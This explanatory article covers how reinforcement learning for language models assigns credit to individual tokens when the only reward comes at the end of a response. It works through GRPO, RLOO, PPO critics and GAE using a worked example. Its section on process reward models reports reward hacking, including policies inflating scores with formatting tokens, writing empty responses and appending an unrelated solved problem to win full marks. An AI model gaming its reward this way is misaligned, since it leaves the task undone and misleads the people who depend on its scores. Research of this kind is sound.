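# Estimating which tokens earned the reward: token-level credit in language-model reinforcement learning without process reward models

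## One reward for a whole response

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to improve the reasoning of large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Usually, the model gets a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and writes a response. A program then compares the final answer with the correct one and gives the whole response a single score, called the outcome reward, which is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored well and lowers it for the tokens in responses that scored badly.

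Zhang's (2026) survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents, models that work over many turns with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more before they are scored. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token or step contributed to the final score. Zhang counts 56 papers between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new credit assignment method for language models.

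The best-known example of the recipe is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it on one score per response, the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. For each question the model wrote 16 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit later raised to 65,536. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Any case for finer credit therefore has to start from the fact that one reward per response is enough to teach a model a great deal.

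### Text as a sequence of states and actions

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and rewards. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) applies this frame to text. The state sₜ is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text deterministically, so the only randomness is in which token the model picks. The reward is zero at every token until the response ends, when the model receives the outcome reward R. A trajectory is a full run from the prompt to the end, which for text is just the response.

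In this environment, anyone can return to an earlier state by feeding the partial text back into the model, an option that a robot or a video game usually lacks. Agents lose some of this ability because a web page or database may have changed in the meantime, and the conversation text may omit facts about the environment that affect the outcome. Zhang therefore treats an agent's whole turn as one action, taken in a state the model only partly sees.

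### Value, advantage and a five-step example

The value of a state is the expected reward if the current model continues from there:

V(s) = E[R | s]

With a reward of 1 or 0, V(s) is the model's chance of success from state s onward. A half-written solution that the model would finish correctly 9 times in 10 has a value of 0.9. Value depends on the model as well as the state, so the same half-written solution would have a higher value for a stronger model.

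The advantage of a token is how much taking it changes the expected reward, compared with the model's average choice at that state. Since appending a token leads to exactly one next state, and no reward arrives along the way, the advantage is the difference between two values:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the last token, the actual reward R replaces V(sₜ₊₁). The advantages of all tokens in a step add up to the change in value across that step, so the same calculation works for steps.

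Consider a correct response, with reward 1, in five steps. Before the model writes anything, its chance of success on this prompt is 0.4.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Key idea | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Linking phrase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clumsy algebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Final answer | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

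The key idea gets most of the credit. The two phrases get none, since the model was exactly as likely to succeed after them as before. The clumsy algebra gets a small penalty because it made an error more likely, even though the model recovered and the response was correct. The five differences sum to 0.6, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.4. The sum always equals the reward minus the starting chance, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

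The example is simplified, but real responses can follow a similar pattern. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the chance of success on a sample of MATH, a set of competition-level problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one response they show in detail, the model reaches the key insight in a single step and always finishes correctly from then on.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

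The model's policy, written π(a | s), is the probability it gives to token a in state s. Training changes the model's parameters to raise J, the expected reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of change:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the parameter change that would make the token aₜ more likely in its state, and the advantage is the weight on that change. A positive weight makes the token more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero has no effect.

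The true advantages are unknown, so every practical algorithm uses an estimate. The oldest, REINFORCE, uses the reward the response received minus a baseline b, which reduces noise in the update without changing its average. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the model succeeds on a given prompt 95% of the time. Without a baseline, each success pushes its tokens up with weight 1 and each failure has no effect. With a baseline of 0.95, a success has weight +0.05 and a failure has weight −0.95, which better reflects how surprising each outcome is.

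Why does the average stay the same? Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the short derivation. The baseline's average contribution at a state is

Σₐ π(a | s) · b · ∇ log π(a | s) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument needs b to be independent of the token chosen at that state. It does not need b to be the same at every state. An algorithm may subtract the value of the prompt everywhere, or the value of each separate state, and both are legitimate baselines.

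### How GRPO and RLOO credit every token equally

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for this kind of training, takes the state-by-state option. It trains a second network, the value network or critic, on outcome rewards to predict V(s) at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two drawbacks. The value network is typically about as large as the language model, and because it receives a reward only at the last token, it may be hard to train to predict accurately at the others.

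*DeepSeekMath* proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead. The model writes a group of n responses to the same prompt, which receive rewards r₁ to rₙ, and every token of response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The formula does not depend on the token position t, so every token in a response gets the same value. Suppose the model answers the prompt of the five-step example ten times and four answers are right. The group mean is 0.4, so a correct response scores 0.6 above it and a wrong one 0.4 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.49, gives +1.22 for every token of a correct response and −0.82 for every token of a wrong one.

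REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does nearly the same thing. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to language models, with the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other n − 1 rewards

In the group of ten, a correct response now gets 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 and a wrong one 0 − 4/9 = −0.44. Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this advantage and GRPO's differ only by a constant factor, here 10/9. Both are zero when all responses to a prompt are right or all are wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards such groups. DAPO still assigns each response's normalized reward to all of its tokens.

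Uniform credit gives every token of a response the same advantage. With the exact starting value of 0.4 as baseline and no rescaling, each of the five steps in the example gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The update therefore reinforces the opening phrase as strongly as the key idea, and it also reinforces the clumsy algebra, even though that step should be discouraged. Each 0.6 is a noisy estimate of that step's own advantage, right on average over many responses. The five values are not shares of a fixed total, so using 0.6 five times does not overcount the reward.

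Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that training with a reward only at the end gives every token equal credit, and remark that this reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler" along with the decisive step. The theorem is about GRPO's estimate of the tokens' advantages. The true advantages are still unequal, as they were in the table. The estimate is uniform because GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt at every position, which a reward given only at the end does not require.

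Ahmadian and colleagues argue that one reward for the whole response is a good choice. Since only finished responses earn a reward, they say, the response can be treated as a single action and partial texts can be ignored. RLOO, which does this, beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. Those experiments were on human preferences about dialogue and summaries, where a learned reward model grades the response as a whole. They do not show whether the same holds for a response of 20,000 tokens with one insight in the middle.

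### Incidental content

Incidental content means tokens whose choice does not change the chance of success, such as a formatting habit. In the example, the opening and linking phrases are incidental, but the clumsy algebra is not, because it lowers that chance. Geneticists say a neutral gene variant "hitchhikes" when it spreads because it sits on the same stretch of DNA as a useful one. An opening phrase hitchhikes in the same way when it becomes more common because the responses containing it also contained the key idea.

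In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, criticized giving a whole response one reward. When an attempt succeeds, he said, "every single token gets upweighted", including those from the wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields one number, which the algorithm applies to every token. He also called it noise. That is accurate for a single update, but it doesn't settle how much of the noise cancels over many updates.

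A reader cannot tell which tokens are incidental just by looking at them. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work. The word could be a verbal tic, or it could start a useful check, in which case the value rises when it appears. The same model mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning, which looks accidental, but performance fell slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This is only weak evidence that the mixing helped, because any extra reward term may lower performance.

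### Why do without a process reward model

An alternative to dividing up one reward is to score each step directly with a separately trained model, called a process reward model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the classic one at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the team trained a model on these labels to predict whether each step was correct. When used to pick the best of many candidate solutions, the model chose a correct one for 78.2% of a set of test problems, well ahead of a model trained only on final answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes how to use such scores in GRPO. A token's advantage becomes the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so credit varies within a response.

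Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Researchers have since automated the labelling, for instance by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many succeed. But *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these labels are often very noisy and depend heavily on which model writes the continuations. Researchers must also train the process reward model and retrain it as the language model changes. DeepSeek cited the resources this takes, along with the added complexity of the training pipeline, among its reasons for using no learned reward model on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

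Its other reason was reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task. Lightman and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they only ranked solutions from a fixed model, and training against the scores is a much harder test. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition problems using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The scores climbed above 0.9 while true accuracy stayed below 4%, and the team attributed 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. They also searched for strings of tokens that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions. Against the smallest scoring model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the most effective strings consisted largely of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack had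 less effect on a larger model of the same family and none on a model from another family. A scoring model with this weakness would reward incidental content directly, which is worse than rewarding it only because it appears in a rewarded response.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour. Policies learned to write empty or nonsensical responses and, in another run, to put the entire solution into one long step. In the experiments of *ScalePRM* (2025), a model attempted the assigned problem and then appended a different problem with its solution. The scoring model gave full marks, and accuracy on real tests fell to near zero. The same paper also provides the best evidence that process reward models can work when they are carefully guarded against such exploits. With constraints on response format, its strongest process reward model trained a 7-billion-parameter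 model to higher accuracy than ground-truth outcome rewards did.

PPO's value network is also a second model, and some process reward models predict the chance of success at each step, which is V(s). But a process reward model's score can replace the reward, while a value only divides it among the steps. Suppose the estimated value in the example is 0.6 instead of 0.9 after both the key idea and the linking phrase. The five credits become 0, +0.2, 0, +0.2 and +0.2. The clumsy algebra now gets positive credit it does not deserve, but the total is still 0.6, because the credits add up to the real outcome minus the starting value. A bad value estimate can send credit to the wrong step, which can do real damage in training, but it cannot make a wrong answer count as a right one.

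## What uniform credit does to incidental tokens

In the five-step example, uniform credit gives the opening phrase a weight of 0.6, although its true advantage is zero. The algorithm repeats this error at every incidental token of every response. The harm depends on how much of the error cancels when the algorithm adds up many responses.

### Why the error averages to zero

In Pang and Wang's (2026) derivation in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, uniform credit adds (R − b) gₜ to the update at position t, where gₜ is ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) and b is the value of the prompt.

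Hold the state sₜ and the token aₜ fixed, and average over everything the model might write afterwards. The term gₜ stays the same, because it depends only on sₜ and aₜ. The reward varies, and its average is by definition the value of the state that the token leads to. So

E[(R − b) gₜ] = E[(V(sₜ₊₁) − b) gₜ]

Now add and subtract the value of the current state:

V(sₜ₊₁) − b = [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − b]

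The first bracket is the token's advantage. The second depends on the state but not on the token the model picks there, so it acts as a baseline and contributes zero on average. This leaves

E[(R − b) gₜ] = E[A(sₜ, aₜ) gₜ]

The right-hand side is the update that exact token-level credit would give, so uniform credit and exact credit have the same expected gradient at every position. At an incidental position, the advantage is zero whichever token the model picks, so the position contributes nothing to the gradient on average.

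Karpathy is right that every token of a successful attempt gets upweighted, but the same tokens also appear in failed attempts, where the algorithm downweights them. The derivation requires that the current model wrote the responses and that the baseline does not depend on the response's own reward. RLOO meets the second condition exactly, while GRPO violates it with only mild consequences.

### The noise on a token that does nothing

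Suppose the model opens its response with "Okay" or "Let's see" with equal probability, and the choice doesn't affect its 0.4 chance of success. A single number, the log-odds of "Okay", sets the split. The table shows how much one response pushes that number up or down, before multiplication by the learning rate.

| Opening | Outcome | How often | Weight (R − b) | Push towards "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
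| "Okay" | correct | 20% | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| "Okay" | wrong | 30% | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| "Let's see" | correct | 20% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| "Let's see" | wrong | 30% | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The four pushes sum to zero when weighted by how often they occur. But each response still moves the log-odds, which exact credit would leave unchanged.

If the baseline equals the value V of the state, an incidental token's weight is 1 − V with probability V and −V with probability 1 − V. This weight averages zero, and its variance is V(1 − V). For the opening phrase the variance is 0.24, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. The key idea's true advantage is 0.5, so in any one response the noise on a phrase that does nothing is about as large as the credit the decisive step should get. The variance peaks at V = 0.5 and is zero only when the model always succeeds or always fails. GRPO learns nothing from prompts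 at those two extremes, so every prompt it can learn from has this noise.

The problem is worse later in the response. The linking phrase comes after the key idea, where the chance of success V is 0.9, but uniform credit still subtracts the prompt's 0.4. The weight is then +0.6 nine times in ten and −0.4 otherwise. Its average square is 0.34, of which 0.09 is V(1 − V) and 0.25 comes from using the wrong baseline. Subtracting the value of each state instead would remove the 0.25. Exact credit also removes the 0.09 by replacing the final reward with the value of the next state.

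The noise also grows with length. Every open choice in a response adds its own random push, and a response with one decisive step and thousands of other tokens has thousands of such pushes around a single useful one. Not every token counts equally here. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data* contains a formula for how much one update changes the probability of the token the model picked. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives the change, to first order, as

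Δπ(y) ≈ η A π(y) · Σⱼ (1[j = y] − π(j))²

where η is the learning rate, A is the weight, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. For a choice between two equally likely tokens the change is 0.25 ηA. For a token the model already picks 99% of the time it is about 0.0002 ηA. Noise therefore hardly touches the near-certain tokens that fill most text. It falls on the places where the model could plausibly have written something else, and a choice of phrasing is often such a place.

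### How a neutral habit drifts

Useful pushes add up in proportion to the number of responses, while random ones add up only in proportion to its square root. Suppose the model finds the key idea 20% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when it finds it and 27.5% of the time when it doesn't, which keeps the overall chance of success at 0.4. The average push towards the key idea is then 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.275) = 0.1 per response. The push on the opening phrase averages zero, with a typical size of 0.24. If we ignore changes in the probabilities during training, the pushes on the key idea total 10 units after 100 responses, and those on the opening phrase total about 2.4 units in either direction. After 10,000 responses, the totals are 1,000 and 24.

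So learning outweighs the wandering by a wide margin, which largely explains why one reward per response works at all. But the wandering keeps growing and is ten times as large after 10,000 responses as after 100. Nothing pulls the phrase back, because the reward is the same for both openings. A model also has a very large number of such habits, and some will wander much further than the typical one.

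Researchers who study evolutionary search call this effect genetic drift. Their estimation-of-distribution algorithms keep a probability, called a frequency, for each bit of a string, sample strings, and shift the frequencies towards the better ones, which is close to what a policy gradient does to tokens. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) considers a neutral bit, which has no influence on the score. By symmetry its expected frequency stays at one half, but random fluctuations move the actual frequency towards 0 or 1, where it tends to stay. Doerr and Zheng (2019) proved how long this takes in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*. In one standard algorithm, which moves each frequency a fraction ρ of the way towards the average of the μ best samples, a neutral bit ends up near a boundary after on the order of μ/ρ² iterations,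 so halving ρ quadruples the time. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) gives the matching guarantee for a related algorithm, that a neutral frequency very probably stays between a quarter and three quarters for a period that grows with the square of the inverse step size.

These theorems are about bit strings, so they do not give the rate of drift for a language model. They do suggest that smaller learning rates and more responses per update slow the drift, while longer training gives it more time. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out that the REINFORCE update is much weaker for unlikely tokens, so a phrase that has become rare through drift has few chances to recover.

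Training a language model on random rewards comes close to a direct test of what uniform credit does to incidental tokens. If a coin toss decides each reward, every token is incidental, because no choice changes the expected reward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 this way, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun to add more task-focused data. Each checkpoint had 16 runs of 500 updates, with the same responses and random rewards for both. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the responses, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% on synthetic arithmetic problems. The other 15 hardly moved on average, so the mean gain was only 4.5 points.

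That is roughly how a drifting process should look, with no useful signal, a wide spread and an occasional large swing. But the drift wasn't entirely neutral, because the other set of responses, written by the later checkpoint itself, raised that checkpoint's accuracy by 13.7 points on average, and there is no obvious reason for pure noise to help. Mao and colleagues think that the prompt elicits useful behaviour which some random updates happen to reinforce. Consistent with this, when they trained on prompts of random tokens with no mathematical instruction, accuracy started at 20.5% and stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Other researchers attribute the effect to a detail of GRPO called clipping, though this is disputed.

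### Does GRPO lack token-level credit?

Researchers appear to disagree sharply about uniform credit. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a "fundamental credit assignment failure". He, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that GRPO and RLOO are already capable of "token-level modeling".

He and colleagues define that capability as having an update that is an unbiased estimate of the true policy gradient. Given this definition, their conclusion follows from the derivation above, which they generalize. They show that it holds even if individual tokens carry rewards of their own that nobody can observe, so long as the response's score is the sum of them. Pang and Wang state the result for GRPO in particular. With a large group of responses, they prove,

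E[GRPO update] ≈ (1 / σ) · ∇J, where σ = √(V(s₀)(1 − V(s₀)))

so the expected update points the same way as the actor-critic gradient, the one that weights each token by its own advantage. A finite group leaves an error that shrinks with the square root of the group's size.

All of this concerns the average over infinitely many responses, while Mishra and colleagues' theorem concerns the weights in a single group. Both are right. The practical disagreement is about how many responses it takes for the average to become apparent, which neither theorem establishes.

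Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small NVIDIA model, on grade-school problems with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Every 50 steps, for selected layers, they stacked the gradients of the group's responses into a matrix and computed its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that account for most of its magnitude. The effective rank stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. They conclude that extra responses refine the update without adding new directions, and link this to the loss of token-level credit.

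The measurement is limited evidence. The highest possible rank was 2, 3 and 7 for the three group sizes, so the rank could fall far short of the maximum only in groups of 8. Responses to the same easy problem are similar, so their gradients would be similar under any kind of credit. The experiment did not include a run with token-level credit for comparison, and Mishra and colleagues say it is an open question whether finer baselines would raise the rank. In their runs, larger groups also learned faster.

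Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased in multi-turn tasks with a reward at each turn. GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt where it should subtract the value of the current turn, and it credits a turn with rewards that came before it. By their formula, the error is the sum of past rewards plus the difference between the two values. All of these terms are fixed before the model acts, so the error depends on the state and not on the action. By their own baseline argument, such an error adds nothing to the expected gradient. It does make the advantage estimate wrong and the update noisier, potentially much noisier in long tasks.

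The optimists' headline claims are also stronger than their detailed ones. He and colleagues concede "an apparent margin of error" when a single response is used to estimate an average, and that good intermediate states should have very different baselines from bad ones. They expect methods with state-by-state baselines to have an advantage if trained well. The algorithm they propose samples extra continuations from chosen points in a response, which is hard to reconcile with their title.

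Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that produce a given output from a string function, and measured how often it worked backwards through the function instead of guessing whole answers. Mixing in functions that have only one valid input raised the share of working backwards on the hardest test set from 48% to 93%, averaged over three runs, although the reward depended only on final answers. This shows that outcome rewards can change how a model reasons. The result is less informative about individual tokens, because a strategy runs through a whole response and one score per response is enough to distinguish a good strategy from a bad one.

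### Cancellation between right and wrong responses

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what happens inside a finite batch. Cheng, Huang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every token before and after a single GRPO update. The update's weights push tokens in correct responses up and tokens in wrong ones down, but nearly half of the tokens moved against their response's weight. Correct and wrong responses had almost the same proportions of rising and falling tokens. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained on the correct responses alone, so it must come from an interaction between the two groups.

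The interaction exists because all tokens share the model's parameters. An update that makes one token more likely also changes the probabilities of others. To first order, the change for token j is

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η / N) · [ Aⱼ ‖gⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ]

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, Aⱼ is the weight on token j's response, and ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ measures how far the gradients of tokens j and k point the same way. The first term is the token's own credit. The second, which Cheng and colleagues call coupling, collects the side effects of every other token.

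To find out which tokens affect each other, they approximated the gradients using only the model's last layer. The coupling then splits into two factors,

⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ≈ ⟨hⱼ, hₖ⟩ · φⱼₖ

The first factor is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two contexts. The second is close to zero for most pairs of different tokens. When j and k are the same token, it equals (1 − πⱼ)(1 − πₖ), where πⱼ and πₖ are the model's probabilities for that token in the two contexts. This is 0.49 when both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. Coupling therefore acts mainly between repeated uses of the same token, in similar contexts, where the model was unsure. The last-layer approximation is rough, and it matched the full update's direction of change for about 70% of tokens.

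Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction by removing chosen tokens from the update and measuring the change in another token's probability. When they removed random tokens, the removed tokens had been raising the other token's probability in about 50% of cases. When they removed tokens that were both identical to the other token and low in confidence, the figure was 75% with the full model and 74% with the last layer alone. With the full model, it was 66% for tokens that met only one of these conditions and 43% for tokens that met only the other. The test used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the usual optimizer, because Adam's first step discards most of the information about gradient sizes. The test therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in ordinary training.

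From this they build their cancellation hypothesis. In the group of ten responses with four correct, each correct response has weight +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. If "Okay" opens two of the correct responses and three of the wrong ones, its total weight is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0. A phrase found in all four correct responses and only one wrong one has a total weight of 2.0. In general, a feature's total weight is proportional to the covariance, within the group, between having the feature and having a high reward. Uniform credit therefore does assign different credit to different tokens, through the contrast between responses. The cancellation is the zero average from the derivation, as it appears in a finite batch. Drift occurs when chance makes the cancellation incomplete. If "Okay" happens to open three of the correct responses instead of two, a weight of 0.6 is left over, and the algorithm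 cannot distinguish it from a real effect.

To see which tokens benefit, the team applied two different updates to the same checkpoint, using the same batch of responses. Training only on the correct responses, which leaves no opposing updates to cancel, mostly boosted template and formatting tokens. The normal GRPO update shifted the emphasis to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps. This fits the hypothesis well, but the categories come from a part-of-speech tagger, and a token's grammatical class doesn't determine whether it is incidental.

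A second check avoids that problem by measuring value directly. For a sample of boosted and suppressed tokens, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 continuations starting just after the token and 256 starting just before it, and compared the success rates. They divided the difference by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, because some continuations started before the token begin with it anyway. Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in both correct and wrong responses. The gap was largest among the 40% of tokens where the model was least certain.

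The gap is also small, on the scale of thousandths of a success probability. An estimate from two sets of 256 continuations can miss the true difference for a single token by several hundredths, so the result holds for averages over many tokens but is weak evidence about any one of them. The gap grew when the batch rose from 16 to 96 and when the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 8, as expected if cancellation depends on having other samples. It shrank, and sometimes turned negative, when nearly all rewards in the batch were the same.

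How responses are batched therefore matters. Training software usually splits a batch at random into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. This can separate the right and wrong responses to a prompt, so the model changes between training on one and training on the other. Cheng and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt in one mini-batch, and separately delayed updates until both right and wrong responses were well represented. The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics benchmarks.

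| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Keeping prompts together requires no extra sampling, while balancing rewards discards some responses. The 7-point gain on the first model overstates the benefit, because its ordinary GRPO run collapsed during training and the changes mainly prevented that. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain is under 2 points. The experiments measured accuracy, not whether the trained models learned fewer useless habits.

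### Where the average itself is off

Practical algorithms depart from the derivation in several ways, some much more important than others. Including a response's own reward in the group mean is harmless, because GRPO then differs from RLOO only by a constant factor. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives this factor as 1 − 1/n for a group of n responses, and Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the learning rate absorbs it in practice.

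Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that the resulting advantage is biased for any finite group. When rewards are 1 or 0, however, this changes only the length of the expected update for a single prompt, not its direction. A response's weight, averaged over the possible outcomes of the rest of the group, takes one value for success and another for failure. These two values can be written as a multiple of the reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update.

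In a large group, dividing advantages by their standard deviation multiplies the gradient by 2 for a prompt the model solves half of the time and by 4.6 for one it solves 95% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, not the baseline, as the step that changes what the algorithm optimizes. The division also raises the variance of an incidental token's weight from V(1 − V), where V is the prompt's success rate, to 1 on every prompt. Discarding groups in which every response got the same reward distorts the scale further. In a group of 8 that survives this filter, a correct response always has an advantage of at least 0.125 before the division, even if the prompt's true success rate is 95% and the correct value is 0.05. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation does not correct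 this.

With graded rewards, the direction of the update can also be wrong. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three possible actions and groups of two, where the division preserves which response scored higher but not by how much. As a result, the expected update does not point along the true gradient. A token that makes the reward more variable without changing its average could therefore receive a systematic update. *SocialRL* (2026) finds that the error in direction shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the group size.

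Clipping can break the zero average more directly. The model that wrote the responses is often slightly out of date by the time the algorithm uses them, so the algorithm multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. Without limits on this ratio, the reweighted gradient still averages to zero over all possible tokens at a state, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expected update. To keep extreme ratios from dominating, PPO and many versions of GRPO clip them to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Han and Hu show that adding a constant to the reward then does change the expected update. When the algorithm clips token by token, subtracting the group mean doesn't fully fix the problem, and they recommend also subtracting the average of the clipped gradient term. Without this correction, an incidental token can receive a push that is unrelated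 to the reward and doesn't average out.

Coupling would remain even if all these problems were solved. Suppose "wait" starts a useful check in some contexts and is a verbal tic in others. Exact token-level credit would set Aⱼ to zero for the tic, but the sum over the other tokens in the coupling formula would remain. Each update that reinforced the useful "wait" would also make the tic slightly more likely wherever the model represents the two contexts similarly.

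## Learned value baselines

Using each state's value as the baseline, instead of the prompt's value throughout, requires a value estimate at every position in the response. PPO gets these estimates from its critic, which predicts them from the text without sampling continuations.

### How PPO builds and trains its critic

Developers usually build the value model from a copy of the language model, or of a reward model if they have one. They replace the language model's final layer, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number, the predicted value of the text so far. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that one pass over a finished response gives a prediction at every token position.

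The critic learns from the responses the policy has just written and the rewards they earned. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the standard loss for one response as the average over its positions of

½ (V̂(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

where V̂(sₜ) is the critic's prediction and Gₜ is the reward still to come from position t onward. The only reward arrives at the end, so Gₜ equals R everywhere. A correct response of 2,000 tokens therefore provides 2,000 training examples, all with the target 1.

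Each training target is 1 or 0, but the critic learns to predict the probability of success. If the policy succeeds 9 times in 10 from some state, the prediction with the smallest average squared error against nine 1s and one 0 is 0.9. In practice, the policy almost never writes the same long text twice, so nearly every state appears in training only once, with one outcome, and the critic has to generalize from similar texts. The true values also change as the policy improves, so PPO refits the critic after each batch.

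### From predicted values to token credit

PPO turns the predictions into credit with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method that predates its use in language models. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, build it from the change in predicted value at each token,

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

with R in place of V̂(sₜ₊₁) at the last token. A token's credit is its own change plus the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

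Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The general formula also contains a discount factor, which language-model researchers normally set to 1. At λ = 0, only the token's own change remains. At λ = 1, the predictions after position t cancel, and the credit is R − V̂(sₜ).

The table applies GAE to the running example with a perfect critic, treating each step as a single action.

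| Step | Value before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase | 0.4 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Key idea | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Linking phrase | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Clumsy algebra | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Final answer | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

At λ = 1, a token's credit is the reward minus the value before it. Even a perfect critic therefore gives the opening phrase 0.6, the same as uniform credit, because the value before it is still the prompt's 0.4. The linking phrase drops from 0.6 to 0.1 because the value has already risen to 0.9. So at λ = 1 the critic helps only with incidental tokens that come after the value has changed. The random outcome still gives those tokens' credit a variance of 0.09, which disappears only at λ = 0.

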